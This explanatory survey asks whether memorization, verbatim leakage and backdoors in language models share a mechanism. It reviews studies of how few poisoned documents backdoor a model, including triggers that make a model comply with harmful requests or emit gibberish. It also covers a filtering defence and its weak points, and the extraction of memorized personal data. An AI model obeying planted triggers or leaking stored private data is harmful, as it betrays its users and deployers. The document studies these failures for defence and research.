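# Memorization, backdoors and verbatim data leakage in language models: do they share a mechanism?

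## What memorization, backdoors and verbatim leakage are

Memorization, verbatim leakage and backdoors are three failures of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and all three start in the training data. A model memorizes specific training content, such as a private phone number, when it stores that content in the numbers that make up the model and would not produce it without having seen it. Verbatim leakage is the model's output of training text word for word. A backdoor is a learned rule that changes a model's behavior when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd word or a name. Attackers create most backdoors by slipping examples that teach the rule into the training data, whereas memorization and leakage need no attacker.

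In memorization, backdoors and verbatim leakage, a rare input often produces a very specific output that the model learned from a tiny part of its training data. It is harder to say whether these failures share a mechanism, partly because researchers have defined them in different ways and partly because "the same mechanism" can mean several things.

### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From any sequence of tokens it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The probability of a longer continuation y₁ … yₙ after a prompt p is the product of these steps:

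q(y₁ … yₙ | p) = q(y₁ | p) × q(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × q(yₙ | p, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

A program generates text by picking a next token, appending it to the prompt and running the model again. Under greedy decoding, it always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt always produces the same text. Under sampling, it picks each token at random, weighted by its probability.

Training sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine this calculation. At each step, the training program takes some text, computes a loss that measures how improbable the model made each actual next token, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The model learns grammar, the capital of France, a stranger's phone number and an attacker's planted reply all in this way. The three failures therefore share a mechanism in a trivial sense, with each other and with everything else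 a model learns, so a claim worth testing has to be narrower.

Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later positions, and feed-forward layers, which are made up of simple units called neurons, transform the information at each position. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) illustrate this in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with an invented circuit, much tidier than real ones, that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize".

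### Memorization and its tests

The standard test for memorization comes from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022). A training sequence is extractable with k tokens of context if the model, given its first k tokens, reproduces the rest exactly under greedy decoding. A sequence may fail with a short prefix and pass with a long one, because the longer prefix leaves fewer plausible continuations. Carlini and colleagues call this the discoverability phenomenon.

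The test is cheap, but it registers only what comes out, and text can come out for more than one reason. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, make the point with Bayes' rule. For a prefix p and a suffix s,

P(s | p) = P(s) × P(p | s) / P(p)

The left side can be large because P(s) is large, meaning the suffix is common everywhere. A model may well complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" even if that sentence never appeared in its training data. The left side can also be large because the ratio P(p | s) / P(p) is large, meaning the suffix goes with this prefix in particular. Tiwari and colleagues count only the second case as memorization.

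A more direct way to separate the two is to ask what would have happened without the example. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the counterfactual memorization of a training example x as

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x in S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x not in S]

S is a random subset of the training data, A(S) is the model that the training algorithm A produces from it, and M measures how well that model predicts x, for instance by the share of tokens it gets right. E is the average over subsets and over the randomness of training. To estimate the score for x, one trains many models on different random subsets and subtracts the average M of the models not trained on x from the average M of those that were. The same models can be used for every x. If models trained on a phone number predict 90 per cent of its digits and the others predict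 10 per cent, about the rate expected from guessing, the score is 0.8. For "John Doe", both averages would be high and the score would be close to zero.

This score is element-wise, meaning it measures the effect of one training example at a time, so it can be misleadingly low when content occurs more than once. If forty websites carry the same staff directory, removing one copy changes almost nothing, and each copy gets a low score even though the model has stored a phone number from the directory. Zhang and colleagues wanted the score to filter out common text in this way because they were interested in isolated details. But a low score is wrong for a private number that appears on forty websites, and correcting it requires a comparison that leaves out every copy. The general definition of memorization therefore covers content rather than single examples.

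Retraining a large model many times takes too much compute, so researchers usually use methods that need less. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, compare the probability the model assigns to a training sequence with the probabilities it assigns to similar text from outside the training data. The model cannot have memorized the outside text, so those probabilities show how well it can predict such text without memorization. Other definitions count near-copies, or any text that someone could construct a prompt to extract. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) survey about ten definitions in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*. Two papers that report "memorization" may therefore describe quite different things.

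### Stored content and visible output

A model can store text without outputting it, and it can also output text it hasn't stored. Whether it outputs stored text often depends on the prompt. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) gives an example in which OpenAI's GPT-2, using the same weights and greedy decoding, continues "3.14159" with the first 25 digits of pi and "pi is 3.14159" with the first 799.

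If a model produces a sequence with probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Cooper and colleagues calculate that at p = 10⁻²¹, a 95 per cent chance takes about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, so no user will ever see the sequence. But that probability may still be far higher than the model gives to comparable text that wasn't in its training data, and if so, it is evidence that the model stored the sequence.

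A model can also emit training text that it did not store, such as "John Doe" or a passage that it copies from a prompt asking it to repeat the passage. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can also complete some passages word for word even though those exact passages were not in their training data.

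Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) object to describing memorization as storage. In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, they point out that researchers don't observe memorization directly but infer it from attacks, which rely on prior knowledge such as the opening of the passage they try to recover. They also argue that an encrypted file to which no one has the key contains all the information in the original but is arguably not a copy of it. Their argument concerns copyright law, where calling something a copy has consequences. A question about mechanisms needs only a weaker notion of storage, in which the weights carry information without which the output would not have occurred. A counterfactual comparison tests this without requiring the text to be in one place, like a file on a disk. The objection is still a reason for caution when trying to find a single place where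 the text is stored.

### Backdoors

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write a backdoor as a conditional policy. For an input x, an output y and a trigger T,

p(y | x) = p₁(y | x) if T is in x, and p₀(y | x) otherwise

where p₀ is the model's baseline behaviour and p₁ the behaviour that the attacker wants. Read literally, the formula fits too much. The instruction "answer in German" also switches a model from one output distribution to another, and nobody would call it a backdoor. What the formula leaves unsaid is that the ordinary meaning of the trigger gives no reason for the change.

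An attacker teaches the model the rule through poisoned examples, which are training examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour. Researchers usually measure the result by the attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the backdoor behaviour. A high rate alone doesn't show that the trigger causes the behaviour, since a model that misbehaves on every input would also score 100 per cent. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) therefore also measure how often the model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger (clean accuracy) and on inputs with a similar-looking but different trigger (near-trigger accuracy).

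The attacker's p₁ may be a single fixed sentence or a manner of responding. Souly and colleagues work with triggers that make a model switch from English to German, or comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. These behaviors clearly differ from memorization, because a reply that has to suit the user's question cannot simply be a stored string. A trigger with a fixed reply is much more like a memorized record, so it is the better case for comparison.

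### A phone number and a planted word

Take a name that occurs once in the training data and an invented word that an attacker has planted there:

| | Memorized record | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | One directory entry: "Ilse Quarnby, phone 555-0148" | 200 questions on unrelated subjects, each containing "velmorite" and each followed by "Service unavailable." |
| Rare cue | The name | The planted word |
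| Set output | The number | The fixed reply |
| Test | The opening of the directory entry as prompt | New questions that contain the word |
| Control | A model trained without the entry | The same questions without the word, and a model trained without the 200 examples |

The memorized phone number and the backdoor both involve mapping a rare cue to a fixed output. They look alike under Tiwari and colleagues' Bayesian ratio, because the number is much more likely after the name than elsewhere, and the reply is much more likely after the planted word. But the phone number belongs to one record, and anything in that record, including the directory's layout, may help the model recall it, whereas the backdoor has to work on questions the model never saw in training. A model that stored the 200 poisoned examples individually would reproduce them all but answer a new question containing the planted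 word normally, so it would leak poisoned text without having a backdoor.

The element-wise score also differs between the two. Without the directory entry, the model no longer produces the number. The backdoor still works if any one of the 200 poisoned examples is removed, so each example scores near zero, and their combined effect shows only when all of them are removed. In this respect the backdoor is more like the number on forty websites than the number in one directory.

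The contrast is not perfectly sharp, because a stored record may also work outside its original context. For example, the model might give Quarnby's number after "You can reach Ilse Quarnby on", which does not appear in its training data. How far this extends has to be tested.

*Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024) treats backdoors as one of two kinds of memorized "artifact" and defines both on sequences of numbers. In a noise artifact, some entries are off by one, so that 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 becomes 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 11. In a backdoor artifact, a constant replaces every number after a trigger. If the trigger is 10 and the constant is 2, then 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 becomes 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 2, 2. For both kinds, the paper reports the share of planted sequences that the model completes exactly. A model could score high by storing each planted sequence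 separately, so a high score doesn't show that it has learned a rule that carries over to new inputs.

### Locating and removing learned content

Researchers often use activation patching to find the parts of a model behind a behaviour. The method replaces an internal value from one run of the model with the value from another run. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the researcher runs the model on the prompt "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal values. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites one component's value with the saved one, and checks whether the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for every component shows which ones carry the difference between the prompts. For the backdoor, the natural pair is the same question with and without "velmorite".

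Swapping a value from a run that shows the behaviour into a run that does not tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The reverse swap tests whether the component is necessary. If a behaviour needs two components at once, restoring either alone does nothing, but breaking either one destroys the behaviour. If either component is enough, breaking one has no effect because the other still produces the behaviour. Real models do contain such backup components, and an experimenter who tries only one direction can miss part of a circuit.

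Localization means finding the weights, neurons or attention heads on which a behaviour depends. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) defines the result as the set of components whose importance score exceeds a threshold. The size of the set therefore depends on the threshold, as does its overlap with any other set.

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain training data had not been used. *Position* (2026), a paper on loose uses of the term, argues that the correct comparison is with a model retrained without those data. Many methods called unlearning instead lower the probability of particular outputs or teach the model to refuse. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) also distinguishes removal from suppression. If asked for Quarnby's number, a model retrained without the directory might well give a wrong number, whereas a suppressed model declines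 and may still hold the right one. Similarly, a filter that blocks the words "Service unavailable" leaves the backdoor's response to "velmorite" in the weights.

### Four senses of "shared mechanism"

Unlike memorization and backdoors, leakage is a visible behaviour. Memorization is its usual cause, so the two are connected by definition. The open questions are whether backdoors and memorized records have a common basis, and whether a backdoor trigger can prompt a model to output memorized text. "Common basis" can mean four things.

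Verbatim leakage and backdoors could share a mechanism in the sense that both arise under the same data conditions. These conditions are how many examples each needs, how rare the cue must be, and whether the number of examples or their share of the training set matters. An experimenter could plant invented phone numbers and poisoned examples in one training set and vary the amount of each. If the model learned both from about the same number of examples, and adding clean data affected both similarly, that would favour a common cause. Evidence against a common cause would be that exact repetition strengthened memorization of the phone number while the backdoor needed varied examples.

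The behaviours may instead share training dynamics, meaning when the model acquires each one and how long it lasts. Suppose the model has seen the number and the planted word equally often, and training then continues on clean text. If the dynamics are shared, the model should have learned both at a similar point and should forget them at a similar rate. If the backdoor long outlasts the number, or the reverse, that would be evidence against shared dynamics. Exposure must be equal because a difference in how many examples the model saw could produce the gap without any difference in mechanism.

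Most people probably use "mechanism" to mean internal components. The best evidence for a shared mechanism would be a small set of heads or neurons whose disruption breaks both the recall of the number and the planted reply but leaves ordinary predictions intact. Some overlap is certain because every output passes through the final layers, so the overlap between the two failures has to exceed the overlap either has with something harmless, such as the recall of well-known facts. Separate sets would be evidence against a shared mechanism, but only weak evidence until the experimenter has ruled out backup components.

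The failures can also be compared by how they respond to interventions. They share a mechanism in a practical sense if a method built to erase memorized text, without using poisoned examples, also lowers the attack success rate and leaves the model's general ability intact. If the method removes the text but the backdoor stays, they are separate in that sense. General ability matters here because a treatment that damages the whole model would lower both memorization and attack success whether or not they were related. Even a common response doesn't establish that the failures depend on common components. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) describes a case in which successful edits to 16 attention heads looked like very strong evidence that a model's truthfulness depended on those heads in particular, but the localization was wrong.

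## Theory: why a model that fits rare examples can also be backdoored

If training ignored everything that occurs only a few times, models would memorize less and be harder to backdoor. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives the main theoretical reason such training would also make models less accurate. The argument is about classifiers, which assign a label to each input. It applies to language models only loosely, in so far as predicting the next token amounts to choosing a label for the text before it.

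### Why rare examples can be worth fitting

Feldman treats each class of data as a mixture of subpopulations. Photographs of birds, for instance, show many species from many angles, and most of these combinations are rare. In a training set of n examples, some subpopulations appear only once. Such a single example, or singleton, may come from a subpopulation that makes up about 1/n of all data, in which case its label will help the model classify later inputs, or it may be an outlier that will practically never recur. A learning algorithm can't distinguish these cases from one example. If many subpopulations have frequencies near 1/n, as they do in a long-tailed distribution, the best policy is therefore to fit every singleton, including the outliers.

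Feldman also calculates what it costs not to. Let err be an algorithm's expected error on new data, opt the lowest error that any algorithm could reach, and U the expected number of singletons that the trained model still gets wrong. Then

err ≥ opt + τ × U, where τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the frequency of a subpopulation and E averages over the frequencies it might have. Since α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ is proportional to the chance of drawing a subpopulation exactly once, τ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has been drawn once. Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 items, the i-th most common with a frequency proportional to 1/i, and 50,000 training examples. Each singleton (an item that appears once in the training data) that the model fails to fit adds at least 0.47/n to the error, although the rarest item has a frequency of only 0.09/n. About 17 per cent of the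 examples are singletons, and an algorithm that doesn't fit them has an error about 7 percentage points above the optimum.

The argument also applies to wrong labels. An accurate algorithm can override a wrong label when the example has many correctly labelled neighbours, but it has to fit the label of a mislabelled singleton, which has none. An attacker can exploit this with training examples that contain an invented word, because they form a tiny subpopulation in which all the labels agree and nothing in the clean data contradicts them.

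Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on image classifiers. Accuracy fell significantly when they removed the memorized examples from training, and they found many pairs of similar images in which the model's performance on the test image depended on a single unusual training image. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), cites the image and language results as support, but says it is unclear whether typical datasets resemble the settings in which theorists have proved memorization necessary. Memorization may also help more widely than Feldman's model suggests. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) reports that memorized rare examples can help a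 model with inputs that combine them.

But a label contains much less information than a phone number. The long-tail argument explains why successful training methods fit rare examples in general, but not why storing Ilse Quarnby's number would be useful, since it helps a model predict almost no other text. However, Feldman points to later work showing that, for some data distributions, a model must memorize information about whole examples to get close to the lowest possible error.

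### Spare capacity

Feldman's theory concerns memorization that the task requires, whereas *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) studies the capacity that the task leaves unused. A classifier that labels all clean inputs correctly may still be free to assign any label to inputs that never occur naturally, and an attacker can use that freedom to plant a backdoor.

Their measure of it is the memorization capacity. Let H be the set of classifiers that the learning algorithm can choose from, D the distribution of clean inputs and h* the correct classifier. The memorization capacity is the largest number k of non-overlapping, non-empty sets of inputs X₁ … Xₖ such that, for every choice of labels b₁ … bₖ (each +1 or −1), H contains a classifier h with

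h(x) = bᵢ for every x in Xᵢ, and P(h(x) = h*(x)) = 1 for x drawn from D

This capacity counts how many irrelevant sets the classifier could label in any way without making mistakes on clean data. For backdoors, the sets that matter are those an attacker can produce by adding a trigger to clean inputs. Manoj and Blum prove that a successful backdoor attack exists if and only if the capacity for these sets is at least one.

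The number of poisoned examples that suffices is of the order of

(VC(H) + log(1/δ)) / ε

where ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail and δ is the probability that the whole attack fails. VC(H), the VC dimension, is the largest number of points that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. The number of clean examples doesn't appear, so the poisoned share of the training set can be as small as one likes.

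Linear classifiers illustrate both outcomes. If inputs have d coordinates but clean data occupy only s dimensions, the capacity is at least d − s, and the attacker can plant a separate backdoor in each unused direction. If clean data fill a convex region around the origin, linear classifiers through the origin have zero capacity, because any change to the classifier makes it wrong on some clean inputs.

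These theorems are less decisive for large networks than they seem. They require a classifier that makes no errors on clean data, so they don't rule out an attacker who accepts a few errors. Because the VC dimension of a neural network grows with the number of its weights, the formula would also require billions of poisoned examples for a model with billions of weights, far more than the near-constant number that Souly and colleagues needed in practice.

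Manoj and Blum note that their notion of memorization differs from the one in the long-tail theory, because it concerns capacity beyond what the learning problem requires. A lookup table stores each training input with its label and guesses on everything else. It fits every singleton and has spare capacity for inputs that never occur naturally. But storing poisoned examples doesn't give it a backdoor, just as storing the 200 "velmorite" examples one by one wouldn't, because the trigger has no effect on inputs outside the table. So the capacity to store rare examples makes room for a backdoor, but the model also has to extend the trigger's effect to inputs it hasn't stored.

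### A linear model with an unused coordinate

A linear model does this extending automatically. Take one with three weights,

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

that predicts +1 when f is positive and −1 when it is negative. Clean inputs use only the first two coordinates: (2, 1, 0) has the label +1 and (1, 2, 0) the label −1. The weights (1, −1, 0) fit both exactly. With the loss ½(f − y)² for an example with label y, each training step changes each weight by

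wⱼ ← (1 − ηλ)wⱼ − η(f − y)xⱼ

where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay, a setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step. Let η be 0.0001 and λ be 0.1.

Now suppose an attacker plants one example, (0, 1, 100), with the label +1. The model scores it −1, so f − y is −2, and a single step raises w₃ by 0.0001 × 2 × 100 = 0.02 but w₂ by only 0.0002. The planted example now scores about −1 + 0.02 × 100 = +1. This one example has installed a backdoor, because (1, 2, 100), which was never in the training data, also scores about +1, while (1, 2, 0) still scores about −1.

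The model stores a canary, a made-up record used to measure memorization, through the same operation on the same weight that installs the backdoor. If the input (0, 0, 100) stands for an invented name and the target 5 for its number, one step sets w₃ to 0.0001 × 5 × 100 = 0.05, and the model then returns 0.05 × 100 = 5.

What happens next is also the same for both. On every clean input x₃ is zero, so the gradient for w₃, (f − y)x₃, is zero too, and no amount of clean data pushes on that weight. Only weight decay erodes it. Each step multiplies it by 1 − 0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.99999, so it halves after

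ln 2 / −ln(0.99999) ≈ 0.6931 / 0.00001 ≈ 69,300 steps

The table shows the backdoor's scores, rounded:

| Input | Before planting | Just after | After 69,300 clean steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 0) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| (1, 2, 100) | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| (1, 2, 200) | −1 | +3 | +1 |

At the half-life the original trigger is on the point of failing, but an attacker who can double its strength gains another 69,300 steps.

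### One poisoned example

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove that a single example can be enough more generally, even when the attacker has no access to the other training data. Their attacker knows only the training method, the number n of training examples and general facts such as the maximum length R of a clean input. For linear classifiers, they assume a standard loss with a setting C that determines how much fitting the data counts against keeping the weights small. The attacker adds one example of length r in a random direction. If no clean input has a cosine similarity of τ or more with that direction, the backdoor works when

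r > ½(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

In a direction that clean data don't use, τ is zero and the condition becomes r > 1/√C, however large the training set. The poisoned classifier then behaves exactly like a clean one on all clean inputs, as in the three-weight model. In any other direction, clean examples may counteract the planted example, which must be long enough to outweigh their combined effect. With C = 1, R = 1 and τ = 0.01, the planted example must have a length of about 100 for 10,000 training examples and about 10,000 for a million.

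Peinemann and colleagues extend the proof to ReLU networks, a common type of neural network, provided the layers are wide and training moves the weights only a limited distance from their random starting values. In their classification experiments, one poisoned example redirected every input containing the trigger. The poisoned example was often no larger than ordinary data, but on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the trigger added at test time was about four times as large as the largest clean image.

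Someone who poisons a language model can repeat a trigger or vary the text around it, but can't make it arbitrarily strong, because a word is either present or absent. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that one document can backdoor a chatbot. But it does rule out distinguishing memorization from backdoors on the grounds that a memorized record comes from one example and a backdoor always needs many.

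### Where real networks depart from the linear model

In a real network, no weight is used only for the trigger. The closest equivalent is the input embedding of a very rare token, since training on text without that token doesn't directly change it. But the later layers that process this embedding also process ordinary text, so clean training keeps changing them.

Measurements are consistent with this theory. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) multiplies the decay factors of all training steps, as in the half-life calculation, and compares the result with how fast models forget benchmark questions planted in their training data. A model with 124 million weights forgot the questions faster than decay alone would predict, and it forgot them even without weight decay. In OLMo-7B, an open language model, inserting each question four times raised accuracy by an average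 of 17 percentage points, and 25,000 further steps removed 87 per cent of that gain. The three-weight model would lose only 22 per cent over the same number of steps. This comparison is rough because OLMo has its own learning rates. The paper also cautions that benchmark questions may not fade in the same way as random strings and unique personal details, which are closer to a canary or an invented trigger.

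Clean data also usually vary at least slightly in every direction. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* that, in high-dimensional linear models with squared loss, the most damaging trigger direction is the one in which clean data vary least. This extends an earlier analysis of ridge regression, and the unused coordinate is the extreme case. They also find that a stronger trigger in training can weaken the attack if the trigger used later has a fixed strength. In the three-weight model, this happens because a stronger trigger needs a smaller weight. If the attacker had planted the value 1,000 instead of 100, a weight of 0.002 would have been enough to fit the example, and a later trigger of 100 would have added only 0.2 to the score.

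Real networks also learn features, which makes them easier to backdoor than linear models. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) compares a linear classifier with a single neuron that can respond to the square of a feature. If π is the poisoned share of the data, the linear classifier needs a trigger strength proportional to π^(−1/2), because it picks up the trigger only through a shift in the average of the poisoned examples. The neuron can learn to detect the trigger specifically, so it needs a strength proportional to only π^(−1/4). If the poisoned share falls by a factor of 100, the trigger must be ten times as strong for the linear classifier but only about 3.2 times as strong for the neuron. The proof assumes that the neuron has already aligned itself with the trigger. In experiments that trained all the weights together, the neuron reached between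 60 and 95 per cent of the maximum alignment.

This result covers triggers that must work on new inputs. It doesn't establish that feature learning makes a single record easier to store by the same amount, so the exact match between canary and backdoor may hold only in linear models.

### Backdoors as "element-wise" memorization

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization*, go further and argue that a backdoor simply is a kind of memorization. They contrast "sample-wise" memorization, in which a model retains a whole training example, with "element-wise" memorization, in which it ties one part of an input to an output. An element here is a word, phrase, sentence structure or style, not a training example as in the counterfactual score of Zhang and colleagues. A model has β-memorization of a trigger element e with target label y if,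 for every input x that lacks e and that the model doesn't already label y,

P(M(x ⊕ e) = y) ≥ β

where M is the model and x ⊕ e is the input with the element added. This is close to a worst-case attack success rate, with β as its minimum.

Their theorem links such memorization to duplication frequency, the share of training examples that contain the element. Let N be the number of training examples with the trigger, all carrying the attacker's label. Let R̂ be the model's error on them, meaning how often it fails to give that label, and R its error on new inputs with the trigger. If training selects one of d possible models, then with probability at least 1 − δ

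R < R̂ + √((ln d + ln(1/δ)) / 2N)

As N grows, the last term shrinks, and so does the upper bound on the backdoor's failure rate. Wang and colleagues conclude that duplicated elements are necessary for a successful attack.

The theorem doesn't show that duplication is necessary. More poisoned examples lower its upper bound on the error, but the true error can be far below that bound even when N is one, as it is in the three-weight model. Proving duplication necessary would require a lower bound, showing that attacks with few examples must fail. The upper bound is also far too high to be informative for these models. The common version of BERT, the language model in most of the paper's experiments, has about 110 million weights. At 32 bits per weight, ln d is about 2.4 billion, and with 692 poisoned examples the last term of the bound exceeds 1,300, although an error rate can't be greater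 than 1.

A deeper problem with using this as evidence of memorization is that the bound is not specific to triggers. It applies equally to the rule that film reviews containing "superb" are positive. Bounds of this form are a standard way to show that a model generalizes, and generalization is usually contrasted with memorization.

Their experiments are better evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters. On SST-2, which has 6,920 training sentences from film reviews, attacks with 1 to 25 poisoned examples succeeded less than half the time. A word trigger succeeded 89 per cent of the time when 0.85 per cent of the training set was poisoned, or about 59 examples, and 100 per cent of the time at 5 per cent. But every added example repeated both the trigger and its pairing with the attacker's label, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Repetition alone is clearly not enough,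 since the word "the" is very common but doesn't act as a trigger.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports poisoned examples that fail to create a backdoor on their own but reliably create one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The backdoor gets stronger even though adding clean data makes the trigger less frequent. The three-weight model can reproduce this. Suppose all weights start at zero and the only training example is (0, 1, 1) with the label +1. Training raises w₂ and w₃ to 0.5 each, so the model also labels (1, 2, 0) positive, although that input has no trigger. If clean examples hold w₁ at 1 and w₂ at −1, the model can fit the planted example only by raising w₃ to 2, so it misbehaves only when the trigger is present. Clarke and colleagues give the same explanation, that clean examples resolve an ambiguity about which feature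 matters.

### The cleaning method

Manoj and Blum had already shown that, under certain assumptions, training a backdoor-resistant classifier is nearly equivalent to filtering out the poisoned examples. Wang and colleagues propose a filter, the Bad Memorization Cleanser, that uses duplication to narrow the search:

1. Train a model on the whole, possibly poisoned, dataset.
2. List every element that occurs in more than 0.5 per cent of the examples. On SST-2 this cuts 15,104 words to 368 candidates.
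3. Add each candidate to examples that lack it. If the model then gives one particular label at least 85 per cent of the time, treat the candidate as a trigger and delete all training examples that contain it.
4. Retrain on what remains.

They tested the method with BERT on three datasets and four kinds of trigger: a word, a sentence, a sentence structure and a writing style. The average attack success rate fell from 93.41 to 11.20 per cent, while accuracy on clean inputs fell from 92.74 to 91.89 per cent. Most of the remaining successes would occur even without a backdoor. For the sentence-structure trigger on SST-2, the rate was still 35.66 per cent after cleaning, but a model trained without any poisoned examples also gave the target label 29.87 per cent of the time. A smaller test used Alpaca 7B, which writes answers instead of choosing labels, with "Joe Biden" as a trigger for negative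 replies. Cleaning cut the success rate from 44.5 per cent to zero and barely changed the quality of the answers.

The fixed threshold is a weakness. Wang and colleagues argue that attackers can't stay below it because rarer triggers fail, but they tested this on a dataset of 6,920 examples. If 59 poisoned examples also sufficed in a dataset of a million, the trigger would occur in about 0.006 per cent of examples, and step 2 would miss it. This is a realistic concern because Souly and colleagues report that the number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant as datasets grow.

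The method's success also provides little evidence about whether backdoors are memorization, because deleting the poisoned examples and training again should remove a backdoor whatever mechanism produced it. Wang and colleagues didn't measure whether cleaning reduced word-for-word recall of other training text.

### Does the shared name settle anything?

Under the definition of β-memorization, all backdoors count as memorization, but so do many things that nobody would call memorization. For example, if adding "terrible" to any positive review makes a classifier label it negative, the classifier has β-memorized "terrible". The cleaning method had this problem on a dataset of offensive posts, where it flagged three common insults as triggers alongside the planted word. Wang and colleagues call these natural backdoors, but one could equally say that the classifier had learned which words are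 offensive.

A backdoor, like a memorized record, depends on particular training data, but a model can satisfy β-memorization without being able to reproduce a single poisoned sentence. An experiment could separate the backdoor from recall of the poisoned examples by planting the same trigger and reply in either 60 copies of one sentence or 60 different sentences, then measuring recall of the planted text and the attack success rate on new sentences.

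## Insertion experiments: how many examples each failure needs

Models are more likely to reproduce text that occurs often in their training data. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) lists duplication, model size and length of training as the main drivers of memorization found in earlier studies. When a model reproduces text that is naturally repeated on the web, it is hard to tell whether the model memorized it, because much of this text, like the "John Doe" sentence, is easy to predict without memorization. Researchers therefore insert text into the training data themselves, choosing at random what to insert and how often, and compare it with similar text that they left out.

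Insertion experiments seem to give opposite results for backdoors and memorized text. The number of poisoned documents needed to create a backdoor hardly changes as the training corpus grows, but a model memorizes a text less strongly when the same number of copies appears in a larger corpus.

### Backdoors: a near-constant number of documents

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch to test whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights and trained on about 20 tokens per weight, a widely used ratio for efficient training. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions into the training data for each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount, and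 ran every setting three times.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues had the models continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity (unpredictability) of the continuations. Text was visibly broken at an increase of 50. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the training data for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

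Larger models learn from fewer examples, which could mask any weakening of the backdoor by the extra clean data in the comparison across model sizes. The runs at 600 million and 2 billion weights are better evidence that clean data don't weaken a backdoor, because at each size the amount of clean data varied fourfold and the attack stayed about equally strong.

A second set of experiments used a trigger that switches the model from English to German. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia 6.9B, an open model, from its halfway point and varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 per cent. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, not their share. Starting the poisoning early, halfway through or near the end of the original training made little difference. When many poisoned examples were packed into one batch (the set of texts behind a single weight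 update), the model needed more of them. Souly and colleagues suspect that a backdoor requires a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data.

They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. For every poisoned example, they also added a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect. With 50 to 90 poisoned examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to switch to German more than 80 per cent of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

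"Near-constant" is the right word for fine-tuning, since the dataset's size does have a slight effect. For the Llama runs, Souly and colleagues fitted the curve

success = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. Solving it for a success rate of 80 per cent gives β ≈ 30 for 1,000 examples and β ≈ 34 for 100,000. They caution that other formulas would fit about as well.

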